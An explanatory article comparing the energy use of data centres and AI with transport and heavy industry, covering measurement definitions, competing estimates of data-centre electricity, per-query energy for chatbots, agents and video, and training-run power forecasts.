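# The energy use of computing compared with transport and industry, and what a shift to high-value-per-joule activity would mean

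## What is being compared when computing is set beside transport and industry?

The amount of electricity used by computing became a public question after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Phones and laptops use some of it, but most of the argument concerns data centres, which are buildings full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity worldwide in 2025, or under 2% of the world's total. Road vehicles, ships and aircraft together use many times more energy than that, and so does heavy industry (steel, chemicals and cement). But computing is growing much faster, and its owners can afford to pay far more for each unit of power. This raises the questions of how large computing's share could become, and what would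 happen to an economy and the people in it if energy went increasingly to the activities that earn the most from it.

Comparisons between these sectors easily go wrong, usually because they use mismatched quantities. Comparing the size of a site's grid connection with a year's consumption, or a share of electricity with a share of all energy, gives an answer that is off by a factor of two or four. A few definitions prevent most of these errors.

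### Power, energy and capacity

Energy is an amount, and power is the rate at which something uses it. The basic unit of energy is the joule. A watt is a unit of power, one joule per second. Electricity companies prefer to count energy in watt-hours: a kettle that draws 2,000 watts for three minutes uses 100 watt-hours. Statisticians who have to add up oil, gas, coal and electricity tend to work in joules, so any comparison of computing with transport needs a conversion. An hour has 3,600 seconds and a terawatt is a trillion watts, which gives:

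1 TWh = 10¹² watts × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10¹⁵ joules = 0.0036 exajoules (EJ)

485 TWh × 0.0036 = 1.75 EJ

An exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules, and it takes 278 TWh to make one.

The same 485 TWh, spread over the 8,760 hours of a year, is an average power of about 55 gigawatts (GW). The IEA puts the installed capacity of the world's data centres in 2025, the most power their equipment could draw, at 114 GW, so on average they ran at a little under half of capacity.

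Part of the reason is that a server (the kind of computer that fills a data centre) draws some power even when idle, and more as it gets busier. The IEA's model takes the idle power and adds a share of the gap between idle and maximum power, in proportion to how busy the server is. In a made-up example, a server that draws 300 watts idle and 1,000 watts at most, and is busy 40% of the time, averages 300 + 0.4 × 700 = 580 watts. Companies also fill their buildings gradually, and they often ask for a bigger grid connection than they need at first. The figure in a news story about a "one-gigawatt data centre" is therefore a maximum. Such a site would use 8.8 TWh a year at full power, but 4.2 TWh at the 48% that the IEA reports as the world average.

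Even careful writers sometimes compare numbers that measure different things. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, projects that American AI data centres could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends hold. For scale, it notes that the whole US industrial sector consumed an average of 120 GW in 2025. A steady 120 GW over a year is about 1,050 TWh, which is close to the amount of electricity American industry buys, so the figure leaves out the gas, oil and coal that industry burns. The 100 GW may also describe what the data centres could draw at their busiest, in which case their average would be lower, perhaps by half. Both numbers may be correct, but they don't show that AI is about to match American industry in energy use.

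### Final energy, primary energy and two different shares

Final energy is energy as it reaches the user, such as petrol in the tank, gas at the boiler or electricity at the meter. Primary energy is energy as people take it from nature, before the losses in power plants and refineries.

Electricity makes up only part of final energy, because most cars, ships, furnaces and boilers still burn fuel. Das (2026), in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*, reports an IEA figure of 23% for the world today. Data centres therefore look much bigger in headlines that give their share of electricity than in those that give their share of all final energy. The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate through 2027* (2026), and data centres' 485 TWh is 1.7% of that. Multiplying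 by 0.23 gives their share of all final energy, 0.4%. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* supports the same result. It equates a little over 13 EJ with 3% of the world's final energy, which implies a total of well over 400 EJ, and 485 TWh, or 1.75 EJ, is about 0.4% of that.

Computing's share of final energy is smaller than its share of electricity, and the difference varies by country. Electricity supplies 28% of final energy in China, 22% in the United States and 21% in the European Union, according to the IEA's *Strong growth in electricity demand is heralding a new Age of Electricity*. If computing used 5% of the electricity, it would account for 1.4% of final energy in China and about 1% in the European Union.

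Primary energy is a less consistent measure because it depends on accounting conventions. The IEA assumes that a nuclear reactor turns 33% of its heat into electricity and that a hydroelectric dam is 100% efficient. Leaving grid losses aside, the world's data centres would account for about 5.3 EJ of primary energy if they ran entirely on nuclear power, but 1.75 EJ if they did the same computing on hydropower. Final energy avoids this problem and is the better measure for totals. However, it counts a joule of petrol the same as a joule of electricity, even though a petrol engine loses most of its energy as heat and an electric motor turns most of its energy into motion.

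### Intensity and value

"Energy intensity" has two meanings, and people slide between them. One is energy per unit of service: per kilometre travelled, per tonne of steel, per question put to a chatbot. The other is energy per dollar of output. Value per joule is the per-dollar measure turned upside down, economic value divided by energy used. (Joules are tiny, so dollars per kilowatt-hour is often the handier unit.)

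The two kinds of intensity, energy per unit of output and energy per dollar, can change separately because the second depends on market prices as well as engineering. For illustration, a steelworks might use 20 gigajoules to make each tonne of steel and sell the tonne for $600. If the price drops to $400, the energy per tonne stays the same, but the energy per dollar of sales rises by half, from 33 megajoules to 50, and the value per joule falls by a third. Similarly, a software company that doubles its prices and keeps its customers halves its energy per dollar without using any less energy.

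The comparison also depends on whether value is measured as revenue, value added or willingness to pay. Revenue is a firm's total sales. Value added is those sales minus what the firm buys from other firms, and is the firm's contribution to GDP. If a customer pays a chatbot company $20 a month and the company pays $12 of that to a cloud provider for computing, the two firms' revenues add up to $32, but their combined value added is at most $20. Willingness to pay is the most a buyer would pay for one more unit of energy, which can be far from the average value the buyer gets from all the units already in use.

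### Inside a data centre

Servers use around 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. Storage drives use about 5%, and the switches and routers that connect the machines use up to 5%. Most of the rest goes to overhead. Batteries and backup generators are kept for power cuts and rarely run.

Cooling is the main use of energy in a data center beyond the computing itself. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip becomes heat, and operators pack chips tightly, so the heat has to be removed. In newer data centers, a liquid flows through metal plates against the chips and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Each step in converting the grid's high-voltage alternating current to the low-voltage direct current that chips use also loses a little energy as heat.

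Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity used by the whole building divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. A PUE of 1 would mean no overhead. The IEA estimates that the world average was 1.38 in 2025. The very large "hyperscale" sites of companies such as Google and Amazon averaged 1.13. Data centres that businesses run for their own use averaged 1.89, which means they used almost as much electricity for overhead as for computing.

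For AI the chain is longer, because the specialised chips are only one part of the server. Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do a great many calculations at once. Epoch AI has estimated the power drawn at each stage, mostly from the specifications of one recent line of Nvidia machines. The full server draws 1.53 times as much as its GPUs, all the computing equipment 1.14 times as much as the servers, and the building 1.4 times as much as the computing equipment. Together, these ratios mean that a thousand watts of GPU needs about 2,440 watts at the building's meter, so an estimate of AI's energy use based only on the chips' rated wattage will be well under half the true figure. The ratios are for peak load, which is why the 1.4 does not match the yearly averages above.

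### Training and inference

During training, computers process vast amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjust an AI model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output is good enough. During inference, computers run the finished model each time a user sends a request.

Training a recent leading model takes around 10²⁶ calculations, Ostrovsky writes, and a chatbot's reply takes about 10¹⁴. One training run therefore takes as many calculations as a trillion replies, or a thousand for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, though the energy used need not follow in exact proportion. Training the final version of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates, final training runs took less than a quarter of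 the computing used for research and development. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models.

The energy used to train a model does not grow when more people use it, but the energy used for inference grows with every request. The energy of a chatbot query therefore depends on whether the estimate includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word message to a free chatbot does. Another estimate might leave that share out and be equally correct, because it measures something slightly different.

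Training a model and running it also suit different places. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) notes that companies have built training sites away from the established clusters of data centres, because no user is waiting for an immediate response. When a model is in use, the acceptable delay depends on the task. A chatbot's user can tolerate a short delay, but a self-driving car cannot, so its model usually runs on a computer in the car.

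### Where computing stops

Energy statistics divide final consumption into industry, transport, buildings and a remainder, with no separate category for computing. Household phones and laptops fall under buildings, chip factories fall under industry, and the electricity drivers put into a car counts as transport, including whatever the car's computer uses. A broad definition of information technology would include data centres, the networks that carry data to and from them, users' devices and chip manufacturing, and so would overlap with every one of these categories. Comparing that total with industry's would count the chip factories on both sides.

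The 485 TWh is a much narrower figure. The IEA counts the network equipment inside data centres and leaves out the network beyond their walls, such as mobile phone masts. It leaves out users' devices too. Narrower boundaries still are possible, and the choice changes the answer a good deal even when nobody disputes the data:

| What is counted, worldwide in 2025 | Electricity | Share of world electricity |
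|---|---|---|
| Data centres built mainly for AI | roughly 150 TWh | 0.5% |
| Computing equipment in all data centres, without cooling and other overhead | 352 TWh | 1.2% |
| All data centres, whole buildings | 485 TWh | 1.7% |

The figure for AI sites is an approximation, worked back from the IEA's projection that their electricity use will slightly more than triple to about 465 TWh by 2030. The growth rate also depends on which sites are counted. Electricity use rose 50% in 2025 at the AI sites and 17% across all data centres.

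Cryptocurrency mining complicates estimates of computing's energy use. A mine looks like a data centre, with fans, a large grid connection and specialised chips that run day and night to earn digital coins. The IEA identifies mining as a category of computing that it does not explore. An estimate that includes mining will be higher than one for the same year that leaves it out, and a series that included mining one year and dropped it the next would show a fall in consumption that never happened.

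What counts as transport or industry also varies. In the IEA's glossary, "heavy industry" means iron and steel, chemicals and cement, while "energy-intensive industries" also includes aluminium and paper. Fuel for international flights and shipping counts as transport in the world total but not in any country's total, so a comparison of American data centres with American transport leaves out the fuel for a flight from New York to London.

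## How much energy does computing use beside transport and heavy industry?

Road vehicles, ships and aircraft use about 65 times as much energy as the world's data centres. The steel, cement and chemical industries together use about 55 times as much. The table gives yearly world totals in terawatt-hours for 2025 or the nearest year with usable data. The totals include all forms of energy, including fuel.

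| Use | TWh | EJ | Share of world electricity | Share of world final energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data centres | 485 | 1.75 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| Data centres built mainly for AI (part of the row above) | 155 | 0.56 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| All information technology, with networks and users' devices | about 1,200 | 4 | 4% | 1% |
| Road transport | 25,000 | 90 | about 1% | 20% |
| Aviation | 3,900 | 14 | almost none | 3% |
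| Shipping | 3,100 | 11 | almost none | 2% |
| Steel | 10,000 | 36 | 4% to 5% | 8% |
| Cement | 3,300 | 12 | 1% to 2% | 3% |
| Chemicals, including fuel used as raw material | 13,000 | 48 | 4% to 5% | 11% |
| Aluminium smelting | 1,020 | 3.7 | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The first row is the IEA's estimate. The second is also an IEA figure, which Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) compares with 330 TWh for all other data centres. It covers one type of data centre, so if a bank runs a chatbot in an ordinary data centre, that electricity is counted in the 330 TWh.

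The transport and industry rows are rougher, and any of them could be off by a tenth or more. Road vehicles burn around 45 million barrels of fuel a day, at about 5.4 gigajoules a barrel. Aircraft burn about 400 billion litres a year, at 35 megajoules a litre. The world makes about 1.85 billion tonnes of steel a year, at 19 or 20 gigajoules a tonne, and 4 billion tonnes of cement, at about 3 gigajoules a tonne. The row for all information technology is the least certain, because nobody directly measures the energy used by data networks, perhaps 300 TWh, or by phones, computers and other devices, perhaps 400 TWh. The row adds both to the 485 TWh for data centres.

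The last column is based on world final energy use of about 450 EJ, calculated from electricity's 23% share of the total. Climate Adaptation Platform's *World Energy Outlook 2025 Tackles Energy Demands and Fixes* reports a 21% share for electricity, which would raise the total to 490 EJ and lower data centres' share from 0.39% to 0.36%.

Data centres' share of electricity also depends on which total is used. They used 1.5% of the 31,800 TWh that power plants generated in 2025, according to Our World in Data, and 1.7% of what customers consumed, which is the figure in the table. The two totals differ by 3,200 TWh, more than six times what data centres use, mostly because of the plants' own needs and losses in the wires.

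### How far the ratios can be trusted

The 65-to-1 ratio compares fuel with electricity, which understates computing's energy use. A power plant that burns coal or gas loses more than half the energy in its fuel before any electricity reaches a data centre, and final energy excludes that loss. If all the data centres' electricity came from plants that turned 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, those plants would need 4.4 EJ of fuel, and transport would use 26 times as much energy as computing.

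Road vehicles can also be compared with data centres by assuming that both run on electricity. An electric car needs roughly a third as much energy per kilometre as a petrol car. If the same held for every road vehicle, they would use about 30 EJ, or 8,300 TWh, which is still 17 times the data centres' total.

The figure in the chemicals row is too high, because about half of the oil and gas it includes becomes plastic, fertiliser and other products instead of being burned. Without that half, the three heavy industries use about 40 times as much energy as data centres.

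Aluminium smelting is the closest match to computing, since it too runs almost entirely on electricity. A smelter passes a strong current through dissolved aluminium oxide to separate the metal from the oxygen, which takes about 14 megawatt-hours a tonne. The world makes roughly 73 million tonnes of new aluminium a year:

73 million tonnes × 14 MWh = 1,022 TWh

Aluminium smelting alone still uses about twice as much electricity as all the world's data centres, but the gap is closing quickly. In 2020 smelters made about 65 million tonnes of aluminium using about 910 TWh, 3.4 times the 270 TWh that data centres used that year. Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) cites a projection from the IEA's newest *World Energy Outlook* that data centres will use roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030. That would be about as much as smelters use today.

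### Why estimates of data centres' electricity differ

Every total for the electricity used by the world's data centres comes from a model, because nobody adds up their meter readings. The IEA estimates how many servers are in service from their typical lifetime and the number that manufacturers ship each year, which market research firms supply. It multiplies the number of servers of each type by the power that one draws, adds storage drives and network equipment, and scales up the result for cooling and other overhead.

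The IEA bases its assumptions about how long machines last, how much power they draw and how busy they are mostly on studies of the United States, and applies them to the whole world. It divides the total among countries using data on regional markets, lists of projects and a 2016 World Bank index of digital adoption. Figures for individual countries are therefore less reliable than the world total.

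The research firm Gartner puts data centres' electricity use at 447 TWh in 2025 and expects 565 TWh in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026). Its 2025 figure is 8% below the IEA's. Gartner also gives a power demand of 104 GW for 2025, while the IEA gives an installed capacity of 114 GW. Dividing energy by power implies that the equipment ran at about 49% of its maximum on average in both cases, so the two estimates differ mainly in how much equipment they assume exists.

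The Gartner and IEA estimates agree better on data centres' total electricity use than on how it is divided. For 2026 Gartner forecasts 175 TWh for AI servers, 195 TWh for conventional servers and 195 TWh for cooling, which add up to its total of 565 TWh. Its growth rates imply 95, 193 and 159 TWh for 2025, so cooling would have taken 36% of the electricity that year. In the IEA's figures, cooling and all other overhead together took 27%. Gartner may count some other equipment under cooling.

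Gartner's and the IEA's figures for AI energy use are closer than they look, because Gartner's 95 TWh covers only servers, while the IEA's 155 TWh covers whole data centers. Adding network equipment and overhead would raise Gartner's figure to between 120 and 150 TWh, depending on how efficient the data centers are.

The data firm S&P Global estimates that data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, about 60% more than the IEA's estimate. The Energy Institute, a professional body, publishes the S&P figure in its yearly review of world energy. Our World in Data attributes much of the difference to cryptocurrency mining, which S&P includes and the IEA leaves out. Mining probably uses between 150 and 200 TWh a year, so a gap of 100 to 150 TWh remains.

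The rest probably arises because S&P starts from the installed capacity of data centres and assumes how heavily their owners use it. With the IEA's figure of 114 GW for installed capacity, each percentage point of average use adds 10 TWh a year, so assuming 60% use instead of 48% would raise the estimate by 120 TWh for the same servers.

The two series do show similar growth. From 2020 to 2025, the IEA's total grew by an average of 12% a year and S&P's by 14%. A reader can use either series to see how fast computing is growing, but not a mixture of the two.

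Estimates for the United States have had more scrutiny. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* relies on three sources. An earlier review of 258 estimates in 46 publications had found only two sources he considered reliable. The three are the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory; the IEA, which adapted the laboratory's method to make global estimates; and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which lists existing and announced building projects and assumes how many will be finished and how heavily they will be used.

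EPRI estimates that American data centres used 177 to 192 TWh in 2024, and the IEA estimates 183 TWh. This fits Mytton's conclusion that estimates of past use now broadly agree. The estimates for 2023 differ more, with Lawrence Berkeley at 176 TWh and the IEA's latest series at 154 TWh. Gartner is further from the IEA, as it expects 204 TWh in 2026, less than the 224 TWh the IEA gives for 2025.

Together, these estimates support a world total for 2025 of 450 to 500 TWh without cryptocurrency, or perhaps 600 TWh if the capacity-based method is more accurate. Even the highest figure, 788 TWh (2.8 EJ) with cryptocurrency mining included, is about one-fortieth of the energy used by transport.

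### Thirty gigawatts of AI chips

Epoch AI has estimated that running all the AI chips that the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW. Multiplying that by the 8,760 hours in a year is not a valid way to estimate AI's annual energy use. It gives 263 TWh, which is 70% more than the IEA's figure for AI data centres.

Epoch AI bases its estimate on sales figures for chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It multiplies the number of each type by its rated power, the most the chip can draw, then multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server and the building. The chips themselves therefore account for 12 of the 30 GW.

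The result is a capacity, the power needed if every chip ran at full power at the same moment. Actual consumption is lower for several reasons. The 30 GW describes the stock of chips at the end of December, after a year of very fast growth, so the average stock during 2025 was much smaller. A chip sold in November may not be running until spring, because it first has to be installed in a building with power. Running chips also draw less than their rated maximum much of the time. And the multiplier of 2.5 is a ratio for peak load, so it won't hold at every hour.

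If the stock of chips grew steadily from 15 GW to 30 GW during the year and drew 70% of its maximum power on average, its average capacity would be 22.5 GW, its average draw just under 16 GW, and its consumption for the year about 138 TWh. These inputs are invented, but the result is close to the IEA's 155 TWh, so the gap does not require an error in the chip figures.

The 30 GW can instead be compared with peak demand, the most power that a system has to supply at one time. Epoch AI sets it beside the peaks of New York State (31 GW), the Netherlands (19 GW) and New Zealand (7 GW). The comparison is fair because the 30 GW is also a peak. Grid planners need peak figures because wires and power plants have to meet demand in the busiest hour.

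Fewer than 100 large AI projects have a combined demand of 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom, according to *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), an account of the IEA's November 2026 outlook by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. Those sites would use about 210 TWh a year if they ran at 48% of full power, the average for today's data centres, and 438 TWh if they ran at full power.

### Where the load is

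Most of the world's data centre electricity goes to a few places. In the IEA's figures, the United States and China together use 70% of it:

| Region | 2023 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | Share of world total in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 154 | 224 | 46% |
| China | 84 | 117 | 24% |
| Europe | 66 | 72 | 15% |
| Rest of Asia and the Pacific | 44 | 56 | 12% |
| Everywhere else | 12 | 16 | 3% |

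Africa, the Middle East and Central and South America together used 4.8 TWh, about 1% of the total. The United States accounted for more than half of the growth between 2023 and 2025. Europe's use rose by only 6 TWh over the same period, though the load is heavy in a few European countries, above all Ireland.

Our World in Data estimates that data centres use about 5% of electricity in the United States, and that AI sites alone use about 2%. Some accounts put the data-centre share at 6% or 7%. The country uses roughly 4,200 TWh a year, so that would be 250 to 290 TWh, more than the IEA's 2025 total for US data centres. Growth at the 2025 rate would take the share past 6% during 2026.

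Data centres' share of electricity use varies even more within the United States. In several states they use more than 10% of the electricity, and in Virginia, which has the biggest cluster, they use more than a quarter. Nearly half of American data centre capacity is in five regional clusters. New AI sites are still mostly being built near cities. The IEA found that 19 of the 21 large ones under construction in the United States were within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people.

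This is the main reason computing can cause serious local trouble while using so little of the world's energy. A country that needs more petrol can import it by tanker and store it until drivers need it. Electricity has to arrive at the moment of use, over wires with a fixed limit, so spare power in Norway can't be used in Virginia.

Aluminium makers have needed large, constant supplies of electricity for a century, as data centres do now. A smelter that makes 500,000 tonnes a year draws about 800 megawatts day and night, as much as a very large data centre. Aluminium companies have usually built smelters beside hydroelectric dams or other sources of cheap power, or built their own power plants. Most data centre companies have preferred places that already had good network connections, customers and other data centres.

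### Which uses are growing fastest

Data centres used 360 TWh of electricity in 2023, 416 TWh in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. The 2025 increase was about 70 TWh, or 17%. Total electricity demand worldwide rose by around 800 TWh that year, according to the IEA, so data centres accounted for about 9% of the growth.

Transport added slightly more, contributing over 10% of the increase, or more than 80 TWh, mostly because of electric vehicles. Its growth was more than double the average of the previous decade. But an electric car usually replaces one that burns fuel, so 80 TWh of new electricity for driving may have saved two or three times as much energy in petrol and diesel. Few data centres replace a larger use of energy so directly.

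Buildings were the largest source of growth, with nearly 45% of the increase, or about 360 TWh. The IEA includes data centres in that category, along with air conditioners, heat pumps and household appliances. Without data centres, the category grew by about 290 TWh, four times as much as data centres did.

It is harder to say how much of that came from air conditioning, because the weather can hide or exaggerate the effect of people buying more air conditioners. Air conditioning uses about 2,000 TWh a year worldwide, so growth of 4% would add 80 TWh, a little more than data centres added. But 2025 was mild in some of the places that matter most. An early monsoon held the growth of India's electricity use to 1.4%, after four years above 6%. India uses roughly 1,700 TWh a year, so its growth was about 75 TWh lower than expected, a difference slightly larger than the increase from all the world's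 data centres.

Over a longer period, cooling looks set to matter much more than computing. Cooling accounts for over 40% of the growth in world energy demand to 2035 in all three scenarios in the IEA's new outlook, 金融界 reports.

Industry came second to buildings in 2025, and much of its growth was in China. Chinese industrial demand rose by 3.7%, which was weak compared with the previous two years. But industry uses around 60% of the 9,500 TWh China consumes, so the increase was about 200 TWh, nearly three times the worldwide growth in data centre demand.

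The order is reversed in the United States, where electricity demand grew by 2% and data centres accounted for about half of the increase. The IEA's regional figures are consistent with that share. American data centres used 41 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, and 2% of the country's demand is a little over 80 TWh. Data centres are the largest new source of demand for American utilities that had seen almost no growth for a decade, while for Chinese utilities they are a minor addition to factories, appliances and cars.

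Electricity is also only part of the energy supply. Our World in Data puts the world's primary energy use at 177,000 TWh in 2024, and the IEA reports that overall energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, which is about 2,300 TWh. The 70 TWh that data centres added is 3% of that increase. If all of it had come from plants that burn fuel at 40% efficiency, generating it would have taken 175 TWh of fuel, or almost 8% of the increase.

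## How does the energy of a digital task compare with that of a journey, and does one replace the other?

A short question to a chatbot uses about a quarter to a third of a watt-hour, while a typical American petrol car uses more than 900 watt-hours per kilometre. But a long session with an AI system that writes software can use as much energy as driving several hundred metres, or by one estimate several kilometres.

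### A short text query

The best evidence on the energy use of text queries comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) puts the energy use of the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's chatbot, at 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The figure comes from measurements of machines in daily service, whereas most other researchers had estimated from specifications or run laboratory tests.

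They began by identifying every AI model behind the chatbot, including the ones that only sort and route requests, and the computers assigned to each model. Then they recorded the power going into those computers for at least a day, including the time that machines stood idle in reserve. They scaled the total up for cooling and other overhead, using the PUE ratio, and divided by the number of prompts:

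energy per prompt = (power × time × PUE, summed over all machines) ÷ number of prompts

The AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh of the result, the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overhead for 0.02 Wh each. When the researchers counted only the chips, in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, they got 0.10 Wh. The choice of what is measured can therefore more than double the estimate, and many laboratory tests use a scope close to the narrower one.

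Google calculated its median from averages for each model, not from measurements of individual prompts. It ranked the models by average energy per prompt and took the average of the model that served the middle prompt. A few prompts use far more energy than the rest, so the average over all prompts, which Google did not publish, is probably higher. The figure also leaves out training, data storage, the network outside the data centre and the user's own device. Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, complains that neither Google nor OpenAI explains how long a typical prompt or reply is.

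Other estimates are close to Google's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how it was calculated. A Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, modelled large commercial systems and found a median of 0.31 Wh, with half its results between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, collected 134 published estimates for various tasks and adjusted them to cover the same equipment. Five independent estimates for an ordinary chatbot answer fell between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The 3 Wh figure still in circulation dates from 2023 and relies on early assumptions about the hardware.

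At this level, text chat can't account for much of computing's electricity. In a deliberately generous estimate, the IEA assumes 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, at 1 Wh each. That comes to about 3.6 TWh a year, less than 1% of what data centres use. The rest must go to other uses, but AI companies have not published a breakdown.

### Reasoning and video

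A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, and each step takes energy. Bahi's central value for a reasoning answer is 4.7 Wh, 14 times the 0.34 Wh for a short one, with a range from 1.1 to 34 Wh. Nine of the ten estimates behind that value come from a single study, which inferred energy from the response speed of commercial services and from assumptions about their hardware. Length explains some of the range. *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026) cites 33.8 Wh for a demanding prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5 with 10,000 tokens of input and 1,500 of output. (Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

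The figures for video are even less reliable. Bahi gives 124 Wh for a clip of a few seconds, but the estimates behind it run from 4.3 to 944 Wh. The lowest comes from researchers who metered a fairly small model on one chip. For the highest, journalists at *MIT Technology Review* used a reading for the chips alone and doubled it to allow for everything else. Both groups used models that anyone can download, at modest resolutions. No company has published a measurement for a leading commercial video generator, so 124 Wh is best treated as a rough figure within a range from a few watt-hours to a kilowatt-hour.

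The IEA says that video, reasoning and agentic tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than simple text. Bahi's central values are consistent with "hundreds" for video, which uses about 360 times as much energy as a short answer. A typical reasoning answer uses much less than video, and even the top of its range is only 100 times as much as a short answer.

### A session with a coding agent

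A coding agent is an AI model that works through a software task by itself, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. Each step is a new request to the model that includes the whole conversation so far. Providers cache the results of processing earlier text, so processing it again takes less energy than the first time. No provider has disclosed how much less, and most of the disagreement about agents' energy use comes from this missing figure.

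Couch, who writes software with two or three agents running at once, estimated his own use from the logs on his computer. He started from Epoch AI's estimate that a query with 100,000 tokens of input and about 530 of output takes 40 Wh. Anthropic, which makes the agent he uses, charges five times as much for output tokens as for input tokens, and he assumed that energy follows price:

40 Wh ÷ (0.1 million + 5 × 0.00053 million) ≈ 390 Wh per million input tokens

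Output then takes 1,950 Wh per million tokens. Cached text, which Anthropic sells at a tenth of the input price, takes 39 Wh per million. With these factors, Couch's median session used 41 Wh and his median day 1,300 Wh. He calls the method "napkin math" because prices reflect business strategy as well as cost. His use implied about 75 Wh per dollar spent. As a rough check, he applied that figure to Anthropic's revenue at the time, around $10 billion a year, and got a steady 85 megawatts. A researcher at Epoch AI had separately estimated that the company used more than 80 megawatts to serve users.

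The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather reported much higher energy use per session in The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026). Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts, which led to more than 14,000 requests and 3.2 billion processed tokens. He converted the tokens to energy with three published methods and estimated a total of 170 kWh, with a range of 70 to 330 kWh. That is about 150 Wh per prompt and 600 Wh for his median session. Bahi also gives 150 Wh for a task delegated to an agent, but takes the figure from Hausfather, so it is not independent evidence.

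In *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026) used two methods to estimate energy use from the same logs, which covered ten weeks of one engineer's work, with 42 sessions and nearly a billion tokens. EcoLogits, a widely used tool that counts only output, gave about 10 kWh. Their own model, which adds the energy of re-reading cached text, gave about 250 kWh.

Setting the studies side by side separates how much each person used the agent from how much energy each method assigns to a token:

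| Estimate | Tokens per session | Energy per session | Energy per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 0.6 million (median) | 41 Wh | 69 Wh |
| The Climate Brink | about 10 million (median) | 600 Wh | 53 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, with EcoLogits | 24 million (average) | 240 Wh | 10 Wh |
| Vartziotis and colleagues, with re-reading | 24 million (average) | 5,900 Wh | 250 Wh |

Couch and Hausfather nearly agree on energy per token, though Hausfather used Couch's factors in one of his three methods. Their figures per session differ because Hausfather's sessions were about 17 times as long. The two results from Vartziotis and colleagues differ 25-fold for identical work.

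Both ends of that range are uncertain. In the logs, 95% of all tokens were cached text that the model read again, so an estimator that assigns them no energy probably gives too low a figure. But the higher figure depends on a formula that researchers had checked only on short requests, and Vartziotis and colleagues say that it is towards the high end of what is plausible. When they replaced the formula's value for the energy used to read memory with one based on a common AI chip, their lower-bound estimate fell to about a third. The formula also implies that starting each task in a fresh session would have cut the total by up to 60%.

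Direct measurements exist only for small agents. *AgentStop* (2026) measured an agent whose model can run on a consumer's own machine. The agent used about 3 Wh on each task it failed, and it solved only 18.8% of a standard set of programming problems. If its successes took about as much energy as its failures, it used about 16 Wh per solved problem, including failed attempts.

*WFDB-x* (2026) describes a larger project, a software package that agents wrote in seven programming languages over 15 days in October 2026. The agents read 4.73 billion tokens of input. At Couch's lowest factor, 39 Wh per million tokens, the reading alone would have taken 184 kWh, roughly the electricity the average American home uses in six days.

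### Training runs

The largest training runs were drawing 100 to 150 megawatts by the middle of 2025, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by EPRI and Epoch AI. OpenAI had used 22 megawatts to train GPT-4 two years earlier. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at a site in Memphis, Tennessee, that could draw about 150 megawatts, or 5% of the local utility's peak demand.

A site drawing 150 megawatts for 100 days would use 360 GWh. Ostrovsky compares the energy used to train Grok 4 with a year's energy for a town of 4,000 Americans. If that means all their primary energy, about 77,000 kWh each, and not only their electricity, the total is similar, at around 310 GWh.

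That would be less than 0.1% of the energy data centres use in a year. The training energy per prompt depends on how much the model is used. ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If a model with that much traffic had taken 310 GWh to train and stayed in service for a year, training would add 0.34 Wh to each prompt, about as much as answering it. For a model with a tenth of the traffic, training would add 3.4 Wh to each prompt.

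EPRI and Epoch AI forecast the power of future runs by dividing the growth in calculations by the growth in two things that hold power down. More efficient chips need less power for the same work, and a longer run spreads the work over more days. With rounded historical figures:

4 (calculations) ÷ [1.26 (length of run) × 1.4 (chip efficiency)] = 2.27 times as much power each year

The forecast to 2030 assumes that each year the calculations per training run keep growing 4.2-fold, efficiency improves by 33% to 52%, and runs lengthen by only 10% to 20%, because they already last more than 100 days and companies want to release their models. The power needed for a run would then grow 2.3- to 2.9-fold a year, reaching 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030.

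In this model, energy grows faster than power because lengthening a run lowers its power draw but not its total energy use. Under the same assumptions, the energy used by the largest run roughly triples each year. A four-month run at 4 GW would use almost 12 TWh, as much as 670,000 American petrol cars use in a year.

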